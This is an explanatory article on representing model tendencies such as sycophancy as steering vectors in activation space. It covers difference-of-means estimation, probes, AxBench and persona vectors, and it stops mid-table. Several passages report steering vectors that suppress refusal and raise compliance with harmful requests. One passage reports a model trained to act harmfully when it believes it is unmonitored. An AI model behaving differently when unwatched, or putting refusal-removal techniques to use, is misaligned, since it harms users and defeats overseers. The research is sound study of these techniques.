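# Representing systematic model tendencies as directions that shift language model outputs

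## What it means to represent a tendency as a direction

Large language models have systematic tendencies, meaning that they lean toward certain kinds of responses across many inputs. One well-studied tendency is to agree with the user. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to C when the user adds "I think the answer is C", although the remark contains no evidence. Researchers have found that they can often represent such a tendency as a vector, a single list of numbers. Adding the vector to the model's internal state strengthens the tendency, and subtracting the vector weakens it. Researchers disagree about how well this description holds, partly because they mean several different things by it.

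Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call the switch to the suggested wrong option "caving", and count it only on questions that the model gets right without the hint. In the chat models they tested, caving rates ran from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the kind of hint. Newer models vary a good deal too. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct student work in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, along with a question from the student asserting that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon stood by the correct work in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 46.5%. (The low scores overstate the tendency somewhat, since a weaker model may simply be unable to solve the problem.)

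### From text to probabilities

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the numbers at the end of a prompt can come to depend on a remark forty words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Neither part overwrites what was there before: each adds its output to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for one layer, which reads as follows without a normalisation step:

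h′ = h + Attention(h), then new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. If a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 12, later layers process it along with everything else in the total.

After the last layer the model compares the final activation, f(x) for a text x, with a stored vector g(y) for each possible next token y. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation called the dot product. The result is the token's logit, its score before scores become probabilities. A function called softmax makes the conversion:

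p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′

Suppose the logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 1, 3, 2 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. Then B gets 64% of the probability and C gets 24%. Raising C's logit by 2 gives C 70% and B 26%. Raising all four logits by 2 instead would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Experiments on multiple-choice questions often read the answer from the letters' logits. Gupta, Zhang and Jin checked this shortcut on five chat models and found that it matched the answer the model wrote on 94% to 100% of prompts.

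A direction is a vector considered without its length, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) share a direction, though the second is twice as long. To steer a model, a researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the number α is its strength. To measure how far h extends along a direction, the researcher takes the dot product of h and the vector of length 1 in that direction.

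A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Adding a fixed vector applies the same shift to every activation, whereas a matrix can make the shift depend on the activation. Vectors and matrices can also be used in output space, the space of logits or log-probabilities. The simplest way to represent "this model favours C" in that space is a vector with a positive entry for the letter C and zeros elsewhere.

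### Three meanings of "bias"

Much of this literature uses the word "bias" in more than one sense. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, use it for a systematic tendency, such as being swayed by a user's guess or by a mislabelled example in the prompt. Such a tendency need not be unfair to anyone. In work on fairness, "bias" means a stereotype. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite test sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and ...", where the pronoun that follows can reveal a stereotype.

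Engineers also use "bias" to mean a constant that a network adds whatever its input. A standard MLP computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the input, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are the biases. Adding αv to the residual stream at every token, just after an MLP, has exactly the same effect as changing b₂ to b₂ + αv. So a bias in the sense of a tendency could, in principle, be stored in a network as one of these constants.

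### From word arithmetic to activation addition

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's models. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), which gave each word one fixed vector, reported that vector("King") − vector("Man") + vector("Woman") is closest to the vector for "Queen". The step from "Man" to "Woman" acts as a gender direction, which researchers later tried to remove to reduce stereotypes. Such arithmetic works less consistently than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

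A language model computes a new activation for each token in each context, so it was far from obvious that similar arithmetic would work inside one. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used a method that searched for a separate vector for each sentence. The method kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted an added vector step by step until the sentence became as probable as possible.

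Activation addition, which appeared in 2023, removed the need for the search. In one demonstration, the experimenters ran GPT-2-XL on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations just before layer 6 and subtracted the second set from the first. They multiplied the difference by 5 and added it while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The addition changed the model's continuation from an insult to a compliment, although nobody had trained the model to accept such additions. They also failed fairly often. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text, and an hour of attempts produced no vector that made the model write in French.

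### The linear representation hypothesis

Results like these fit the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. The phrase was rare until *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, popularised it. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used it in 2025. In the 2022 paper, every feature (a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction W. When two features are present, the activation contains x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are their intensities.

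Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) acknowledged that this wording had combined two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features obey linear arithmetic, and kept the arithmetic as the core of the hypothesis. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes its two parts. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger or more certain feature has a longer vector. In the opening example, the activation after a question about rivers with a hint toward C should be roughly a rivers vector plus a hint vector, and "I'm certain it's C" should give a longer hint vector than "maybe C?". Hewitt built steering vectors that violate each part, and advises researchers to evaluate every intervention by its results instead of relying on the geometry.

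A feature can take up more than one dimension and still follow linear arithmetic, adding to other features and growing with intensity. For example, models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. A tendency could likewise need several directions.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses the softmax formula to explain why a network that learns only to predict the next token would end up with this geometry. Dividing the probability of "king" after a text x by the probability of "queen" cancels the denominators, so the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)). If, in texts that leave gender open, the odds of male against female don't depend on anything else, such as whether the person is royal, then "man" against "woman" has the same ratio as "king" against "queen". The differences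 g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) therefore have the same dot product with every such f(x), so they must agree, at least within the space that these vectors f(x) span, and their shared difference is a direction for gender.

The assumption about the odds is a strong one. Jiang and colleagues also argue without it that, on a simplified piece of the training problem, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, turns the differences for one concept until they all point the same way. Lee and colleagues object to a common use of such proofs, because the proofs concern the last layer, where a single dot product turns an activation into a logit. Experiments mostly find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers, and the reason is still an open problem.

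Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. Smith considers the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because researchers can collect any number of examples that fit without learning how typical they are. Lee and colleagues take the counterexamples, such as the circular representation of the days of the week, as evidence against the strong form. They object that the weak form cannot be refuted, because if someone shows that a feature is not a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some".

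Their remedy is to tie each claim to one model, one layer, one precisely defined feature and one set of inputs. The feature's definition alone can decide the result. In a small model of the board game Othello, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations. Probes trained to tell black stones from white were 62% to 75% accurate, while those trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. Similarly, the claim "sycophancy is a direction" has no definite truth value until someone specifies the model, the layer and the kind of hint.

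### Five claims in one sentence

Even with all of that settled, "this tendency is a direction" can mean at least five things:

1. The position of an activation along the direction predicts whether the model will show the tendency.
2. Adding the direction causes the tendency.
3. Removing the direction stops the tendency.
4. No other direction does the same.
5. Directions for several tendencies add up, so that adding two of them gives both effects.

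Prediction is the easiest to establish because it takes a probe and some examples not used to fit it. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. For example, a probe could detect a trace of a user's hint that has no influence on the answer.

Reading a tendency from a model's activations is also mathematically different from pushing the model toward it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) treats linear storage and linear decoding of features as two separate hypotheses. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes probes from steering vectors as different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If one coordinate of every activation becomes ten times larger and the rest of the network is adjusted to match, the steering vector's entry for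 that coordinate must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the probe's entry must shrink tenfold to give the same reading.

In practice, too, a direction that detects a property well may steer outputs poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied models under conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases scored only 0.156 on the steering measure and caused refusals and repetition, while an average of several probes scored 0.530. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction for answer correctness, which its probes could detect. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the evaluations were small.

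Showing that a direction causes a behavior therefore requires an intervention with a control, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin took the difference at one layer between a chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the base model, the version before chat training, and added it to the base model. On 120 test items, the altered base model gave the suggested wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the chat-tuned model. Adding a random direction did not increase the rate. These rates overstate how closely the two models match, because without a hint the altered model answered only 40% of the items correctly, compared with 79% for the chat-tuned model.

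*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test with a direction for deference to authoritative sources, adding it to prompts that mentioned no source. At the strongest setting, 58.8% of answers flipped to the wrong option in OLMo-3.1-32B and 32.7% in GPT-OSS-20B. A direction fitted to shuffled labels left the rate at its baseline. The effect held in four of the five model families, all except Gemma-4.

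Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a tendency, and deleting it tests whether it is necessary. A strong push might cause caving through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own, in which case deleting the direction would leave ordinary caving unchanged. Researchers usually delete a direction by projecting it out. They replace the activation h with h − (h·u)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction, so that no component along u remains. Yao and colleagues take an example from research on refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector, added it at full length to induce refusal, and projected out its direction to suppress refusal. Both interventions worked, and the paper presented them together as evidence for a single refusal direction. However, the vector's length affects the result of adding it but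 not the result of projecting it out.

Even success at both does not show that the direction is unique. Discussing the same refusal work, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures that would do so. To support uniqueness, a researcher has to search for other such structures and fail to find them.

Two vectors that work well alone can interfere when later layers process their sum. Anyone who wants to suppress both sycophancy and a stereotype in the same model therefore needs to test the vectors together, by adding both in a single run and measuring both tendencies.

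## Estimating a direction from contrasting examples

Researchers compute most steering vectors by collecting responses that show a tendency and responses that don't, averaging the model's activations over each group, and subtracting one average from the other. This difference of means requires no training and is the usual baseline for more elaborate estimators. Its quality depends heavily on which examples go into each group.

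### From examples to a vector

The examples often come in pairs. In the multiple-choice format that *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes, each pair has one prompt and two responses, "(A)" and "(B)", only one of which shows the behavior. The researcher runs the model on the prompt with each response and records the activation at the letter token, at some layer. With N pairs, the steering vector for that layer is

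v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the response in pair i that shows the behavior, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the other response. If the examples don't come in pairs, the researcher averages each group separately and subtracts the averages. For complete pairs the two calculations give the same vector.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that a researcher recorded four of them while a model either caved to a user's wrong hint or resisted it (the numbers are invented):

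| | Caves | Resists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths question | (4, 9) | (1, 8) | (3, 1) |
| History question | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Mean | (3.5, 5) | (1.5, 4) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). Adding it at strength 1 to (1, 8), the activation when the model resisted on the maths question, gives (3, 9), which is close to the activation when it caved on the same question. The second number mostly reflects the subject, since it is 8 or 9 for maths and 0 or 1 for history. This large difference has almost no effect on the vector because each group contains one question from each subject.

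*Steering large language models* explains why subtraction works in general, assuming that the components of an activation add together. If two activations differ only in output language, subtracting the source-language activation from the target-language one cancels everything they share and leaves only the difference between the languages. Adding this difference to a new activation should then switch its language without changing the concept.

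The researcher repeats the subtraction at every layer and often at several token positions. Five positions in a 32-layer model give 160 candidate vectors. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose among them. One is to steer with each candidate and keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. The other is to use a statistic, such as how similar the candidates are to one another.

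*Sweep Less, Steer More* uses a statistic called d′ to reduce the number of settings a researcher has to try. d′ measures how well the two groups separate along the steering direction by dividing the distance between their average positions by the typical spread within a group. In the example above, the dot products with (2, 1) are 17 and 7 for caving and 10 and 4 for resisting. The averages are 5 apart and the spread is about 4, so d′ is about 1.2. The groups overlap because caving on the history question scores lower than resisting on the maths question.

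The last step is to test the chosen vector on prompts not used to estimate or choose it. With 160 candidates, one may look good by luck on the prompts used to choose among them.

### Why the contrast matters

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups, whether or not the researcher intended it. Suppose all the examples of caving came from maths questions and all the examples of resistance came from history questions. The subtraction would be (4, 9) − (2, 0) = (2, 9), which points mostly along the subject axis. Similarly, if the sycophantic answer in a multiple-choice dataset were always "(A)", the vector would include the difference between the two answer letters.

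Even a clean contrast defines a concept only relative to what the researcher subtracts. *who else is steering* makes this point about experiments that test whether models can report a concept inserted into their activations. The experimenters take the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtract the average activation for a set of other words. For "owl", subtracting the average for other birds would leave what separates owls from birds in general, while subtracting the average for pieces of furniture would give a vector that also includes being an animal.

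Sometimes there is no matched set of negative examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the average over the whole dataset, including the examples that show the behavior. This sounds cruder than it is. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the behavior, the overall mean is p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋, where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the two groups. Subtracting it from m₊ gives

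m₊ − [p·m₊ + (1 − p)·m₋] = (1 − p)(m₊ − m₋)

So the direction stays the same and only the length changes. But the substitute doesn't remove other differences between the groups. If a model mostly double-checks its work on hard problems, the vector for double-checking will also capture problem difficulty.

The same problem arises when a researcher chooses between instructing a model to show a trait and sorting its spontaneous responses. For sycophancy, the researcher could tell the model to flatter the user in one set of runs and to be frank in another. Both sets can use the same questions, but the vector may include a component for obeying an instruction to flatter, or for playing a part. Alternatively, the researcher could ask ordinary questions and sort the responses afterwards. This captures unrequested flattery, but the model may flatter people who share poems more than people who share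 code, and the vector would then include a component for poetry. The two procedures can therefore produce different vectors for the same apparent trait. The researcher can avoid much of this problem by sampling several responses to each question and comparing flattering with frank responses to the same question, provided that the model produces both.

The format of the examples also matters. *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites earlier tests in which vectors estimated from multiple-choice answers transferred only to a limited extent to open-ended text.

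### Principal components and probes

The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. It is computed without labels, so it matches a tendency only if that tendency is the largest source of variation. For the four activations above, it is roughly (0.03, 1), which reflects almost only differences in subject. Labels are also needed to tell which end of the component corresponds to the tendency, because a principal component and its opposite fit the data equally well.

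A variant called linear artificial tomography (LAT) subtracts activations in pairs, rescales each difference to length 1, and takes the principal component of the differences. If each pair contains a caving and a resisting response to the same question, the question's subject cancels out, as it does in a difference of means, but it doesn't cancel out if the pairs are random.

A linear probe does use the labels. It computes the dot product h·w of an activation h with a list of weights w, converts the result to a probability, and adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights then serve as a direction. A close relative, Fisher's linear discriminant, has an explicit formula that shows how such a direction differs from the difference of means v:

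w ∝ S⁻¹v

Here S is a matrix that describes how much the activations vary within each group. In the example, the squared deviations from the group means add up to 1 for the first number and 64 for the second, and the cross terms cancel. The formula divides 2 by 1 and 1 by 64, giving about (2, 0.016). This direction classifies all four examples correctly, which the difference of means could not do. The first number is 3 or 4 when the model caves and 1 or 2 when it resists.

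However, (2, 0.016) may be a worse vector to add. Caving raised the second number by 1 in both pairs. The probe gives that number almost no weight because the subject makes it unreliable for classification, but later layers might need the increase to produce caving. A forum comment, *the best vector for probing is not the best vector for steering*, makes a similar point using geometry. The best probe for one feature is perpendicular to the vectors of the other features, so that they don't affect its reading, and it can therefore point in a different direction from the feature's own vector. Pham and colleagues note that the discriminant and the difference of means point in the same direction when activations vary equally in every direction within each group.

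For paired examples, the difference of means is the average difference between partners. Adding it to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector, which is a reason to prefer it for steering. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared it with vectors from principal components and from classifiers on multiple-choice and open-ended tasks, and it did best on most of them.

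However, subtracting the means misses any difference between the groups that doesn't change their means. If caving activations sat at −3 and 3 on some axis and resisting ones at −1 and 1, both means would be 0, even though distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly. Pham and colleagues tried to recover such information. They multiplied each activation by a large random matrix, applied a nonlinear function, took the difference of means in the resulting larger space, added it there, and mapped the result back. When the goal was to make chat models comply with harmful requests, the success rate rose by about 6% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Qwen2.5-3B compared with an ordinary mean-based method, and by less for most of the other models. Gains of that size suggest that the means already contained most of the usable information, at least for refusal.

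### Training the vector directly

A researcher can also skip the contrast and search for a vector that produces the desired output. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, give a clear recipe. They start with a vector v near zero, add it to the residual stream at every token across a fixed range of layers, and keep all of the model's own weights frozen. Gradient descent then adjusts v to minimise

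L(v) = −average over prompts e of log p(target | e; v)

The target might be "owl" after "What is your favorite animal?", or a sentence that a safety-trained model would not normally produce, such as "AI is superior to humans". Each step calculates how a small change to each number in v would change the loss, then adjusts v to reduce the loss. The 2022 method that found a separate vector for each sentence worked similarly, but here one vector has to work for a whole set of prompts.

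Because this procedure optimises the output directly, it can find effective vectors that subtracting natural activations would never give. But it optimises the probability of particular words, so a vector trained to produce "C" after hints toward C, for example, may raise the score of C on every question without making the model more deferential. The remedy is to vary the target answers and then test the vector on questions where the hint points to a letter other than C. Depending on the training examples, the procedure can also produce quite different vectors with the same effect.

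Even one example can be enough to estimate a direction. In 2025, researchers tested this on a model that another team had trained to choose harmful actions when the prompt implied that no one was monitoring it, and harmless actions otherwise. An earlier attempt had built a contrast vector using only prompts on which the model behaved well. Both adding and subtracting that vector made the model choose the harmful action, so the vector did not represent a direction from harmless to harmful behavior.

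The new attempt trained each vector on a single prompt of the same harmless kind. Adding the best of these vectors changed 93.4% of the harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. But adding it also had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, changing 15.9% of the harmful choices to harmless ones.

Results depended heavily on the choice of example. The same researchers trained 24 vectors to suppress refusal in Gemma-2-2B, each on one example. The best made the model comply with 96.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. One example may therefore be enough to train a vector, but the researcher still needs more prompts to check whether the example was a good one.

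In *COLD-Steer*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) describe this as a general trade-off in which methods that need few examples capture the signal less well than methods that need hundreds or thousands. Their method aims for a compromise by approximating how activations would change if the model took a gradient descent step on a few examples.

### How the estimators compared in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested these estimators in the same two ways, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each method 144 example responses for each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Half of the responses contained the concept.

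The detection test measured how well a direction identified new text containing the concept. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers added the vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose how strongly to add the vector and reported results on the other half.

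| Method | What it optimises | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Nothing; subtracts two averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Fit to the labels | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Probability of the positive responses, with the strength set by a detection score | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Trained steering vector | Probability of the positive responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | Variance of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
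| First principal component | Variance among positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | Not a vector | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. In the smaller model, detection scores also gave almost no reason to prefer layer 10 over layer 20 for steering. The difference of means scored 0.948 on detection at layer 10 and 0.946 at layer 20, but its steering score fell from 0.297 to 0.178.

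The plain trained vector's last place is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues rescaled the other learned vectors to length 1, but not this one, because it was hard to steer with after rescaling. Its low score may therefore reflect poorly chosen steering strengths as much as a poor direction. ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, also learns its vector by gradient descent, and it steered best of all the vectors.

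The positive and negative examples in this benchmark also differed in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training responses, and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones in reply to separately chosen instructions, so the subtraction includes any difference in style between the two models. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 in detection, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to recognise from vocabulary. A tendency such as caving to a hint may not show in the vocabulary.

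At the time, prompting beat every vector. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (July 2025) reported that newer methods had narrowed the gap but still trailed prompting on this benchmark. For suppressing a concept, however, one of the newer methods did better than the standard training objective on the larger Gemma-3 models, and it withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated a suppressing prompt. The comparison with prompting concerns which tool is more useful, and a model can have a direction for a tendency even if prompting is a better way to change its behavior.

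### Persona vectors

AxBench tested topics that a model can mention. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied the difference of means to character traits, which are closer to tendencies. It focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), and also tested politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

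A person supplies the name of a trait and a short description, and an automated pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviors, such as evil and non-evil responses. The pipeline then subtracts the average activation over responses without the trait from the average over responses with it.

As expected, adding the evil vector led the models to write about unethical acts, adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

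To test whether persona vectors could be used for monitoring, the researchers wrote system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. They measured each activation's position along the persona vector before the model began its response. Higher positions predicted responses that showed more of the trait. This is a fairly easy test, because the system prompts resemble the ones used to produce the vector. A direction that only represented whether the prompt asks for evil might give a similar result.

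In the more demanding fine-tuning experiments, the researchers built datasets that changed a model's character, sometimes in surprising ways. After training on mathematics problems with wrong answers, for instance, a model gave evil and sycophantic responses and hallucinated. Across the datasets, changes in a trait correlated strongly with how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along that trait's vector.

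Anthropic compared two ways of limiting these changes. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The other method added the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The vector already supplies the shift that fits the data, so gradient descent is less likely to build that shift into the weights. This method limited the trait with little or no drop in MMLU scores.

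The researchers ran a preliminary check on whether adding an "evil" vector damages a model when its training data is harmless. They fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the vector at strength 3. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after the same training without the vector and 72.4 before any fine-tuning.

The vectors also helped to predict a dataset's effect before training. The researchers compared each training response with the response that the model would have given by itself, and measured the difference along the persona vector:

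projection difference = average of [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]·u

where u is the persona vector scaled to length 1. The subtraction matters because flattering data should change an already flattering model very little. Datasets with a higher projection difference generally produced more of the trait after fine-tuning.

The researchers then applied the measure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each trait, they fine-tuned models on samples with high projection differences, samples with low ones, and randomly chosen samples. Training on the high samples produced more of the trait than training on the random ones, and training on the low samples usually produced less. The pattern persisted after a language model had filtered out responses that openly showed the trait, so the vector was detecting something less obvious than explicit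 examples of it. Samples with high sycophancy scores included requests for romantic or sexual roleplay. Samples with high hallucination scores included responses that answered vague questions without asking for the missing details.

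## How an added vector changes the answer

Adding a vector to an activation changes the answer by changing the logits. The arithmetic is simplest at the last layer, where no other layer processes the sum. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and it can give three answers, A, B and C, whose stored token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the final activation is (1, 0), its dot products with the token vectors give logits of 1, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Adding the vector (0, 2) changes the activation to (1, 2), the logits to 1, 2 and 0, and the probabilities to about 0.25, 0.67 and 0.09.

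The vector changed only B's logit. A and C lost probability because B's share grew, and A is still 2.7 times as likely as C. The size of the effect also depends on how confident the model was beforehand. If the activation had been (4, 0), A would have started at a probability of 0.96, and the same vector would have raised B only from 0.02 to 0.12.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained a single vector, added at the last layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. The vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one. Its direction was closest to the token vector for "To", and it raised that token's probability mainly at the start of the response. When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each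 prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so most of the vector's benefit came from giving the response a good first word.

### The effect of later layers

Researchers usually add the vector much earlier. If they add it after layer 12 of a 32-layer model, another 20 layers transform the sum before it reaches the logits. To describe the combined effect of those layers on a small push, researchers use the Jacobian, J. This is a table with a row for each token and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which that token's logit changes when that number changes and the others stay fixed. For a small α,

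change in logits ≈ αJv

If C's row in the table is (0.1, 0.8) and v = (1, 2), then C's entry in Jv is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7, and adding v at strength 0.1 raises C's logit by about 0.17. In the last-layer example, the rows of J are the token vectors, so the formula is exact at any strength.

At earlier layers it is only an approximation, because attention and MLPs are nonlinear. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, note that the error grows with α². Doubling the strength therefore doubles the predicted change but roughly quadruples the error. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the same rule for a push through a single MLP. (J also turns some vectors into no change at all, which matters for whether a steering direction is unique.)

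Within one prompt, the approximation can be very accurate. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, used a simplified Jacobian with 32 dimensions to predict how far a small push at each layer of GPT-2-large would move the final activation along a concept direction, such as toxicity. On every dataset they plotted, the predicted ranking of the layers had a correlation of at least 0.99 with the measured one. The average correlation was 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.81 for the medium one, so the approximation improved with size in this family. However, the pushes were deliberately small, and changing what a model writes usually takes a larger one.

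The table also differs from prompt to prompt. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, computed the Jacobian of each single layer of Gemma-2-2B at 50 different activations and scored how well the tables' dominant directions matched, from 0 to 1. The score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even when all the prompts were about one topic. Steering tends to work best in the middle layers, so a vector that raises the logit for C on one question may do much less on the next.

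### Normalisation and attention

The layer formula given earlier left out normalisation. Before attention or an MLP processes the residual stream, the model rescales a copy of it to a standard size, and it does so once more before computing the logits. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the effect on a small push δ to an activation x, for a common type of normalisation:

change after normalisation ≈ (δ − the part of δ along x) / S

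where S is the typical size of the numbers in x. The part of the push that merely lengthens the activation disappears, and the rest shrinks in proportion to the activation's size. A strength of 5 may therefore be enormous at one layer and negligible at another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, deals with this by also reporting the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

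Normalisation also limits the effect of a large α. Suppose the model in the first example rescales its final activation to length 1. Then (1, 2) becomes (0.45, 0.89), and B gets a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.67. Increasing α turns the activation closer to (0, 1) but never past it, so B's probability can't exceed 0.58. A different prompt, with activation (−1, 0), would also approach (0, 1) as α increases.

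Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that real transformers behave in the same way. Attention and MLPs receive normalised inputs, so what they add to the residual stream stays bounded while αv grows with α. When α is large enough, αv dominates the residual stream, so the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone and the prompt no longer affects the answer.

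For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then uses the weights to average information from those tokens, called values. An added vector can affect the head's output by changing the weights or the values. If it adds the same amount to every token's value, it adds that amount to the average too, whatever the weights are, because the weights sum to 1.

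Sinii and colleagues separated these routes for a vector at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model. When they added the vector after the attention step instead of before, it kept over half of its accuracy gain, so much of the effect went through the MLP or directly to the logits. Adding it only to the values of one head recovered the rest. Changing the input to the attention weights had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector kept about 70% of its gain when added after attention, and no single head accounted for the remainder.

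The effect of a vector added at an earlier layer changes direction as it passes through the model. One layer after the addition, the resulting changes still pointed in nearly the same direction for different tokens, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their average. This similarity fell over the following layers, though it stayed above 0.3, and rose again near the end. The change that reached a later layer was almost perpendicular to the vector that training had found for that layer, which suggests that vectors at different layers improve accuracy through different computations. These vectors came from reinforcement learning on maths, and a sycophancy vector computed as a difference of means may propagate differently.

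A quick way to estimate where a vector will work is to treat it as if it were at the last layer and take its dot products with the token vectors. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering works where this calculation gives the target token a high score. The test's correlation with actual success was 0.63 to 0.92 for choosing a layer and 0.86 to 0.91 for ranking concepts. The test needs a target token, which caving to a hint doesn't have because the suggested letter changes from question to question.

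### Finding a usable strength

The approximation fails at large α, so researchers use trial and error to find a strength that is large enough to change the answers but not so large that the text becomes incoherent. In a strength sweep, they run the same prompts at a range of strengths and measure both the tendency and the quality of the text.

The softmax formula explains much of what happens in between. As long as the approximation holds, each token's logit changes at a constant rate m, its entry in Jv. The token's probability p then changes at the rate

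p × (m − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of all the tokens' rates, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose a flattery vector raises the logit of "brilliant" at a rate of 2 and that of "good" at a rate of 1, and leaves "flawed" alone (the numbers are invented):

| α | "brilliant" | "good" | "flawed" |
|---|---|---|---|
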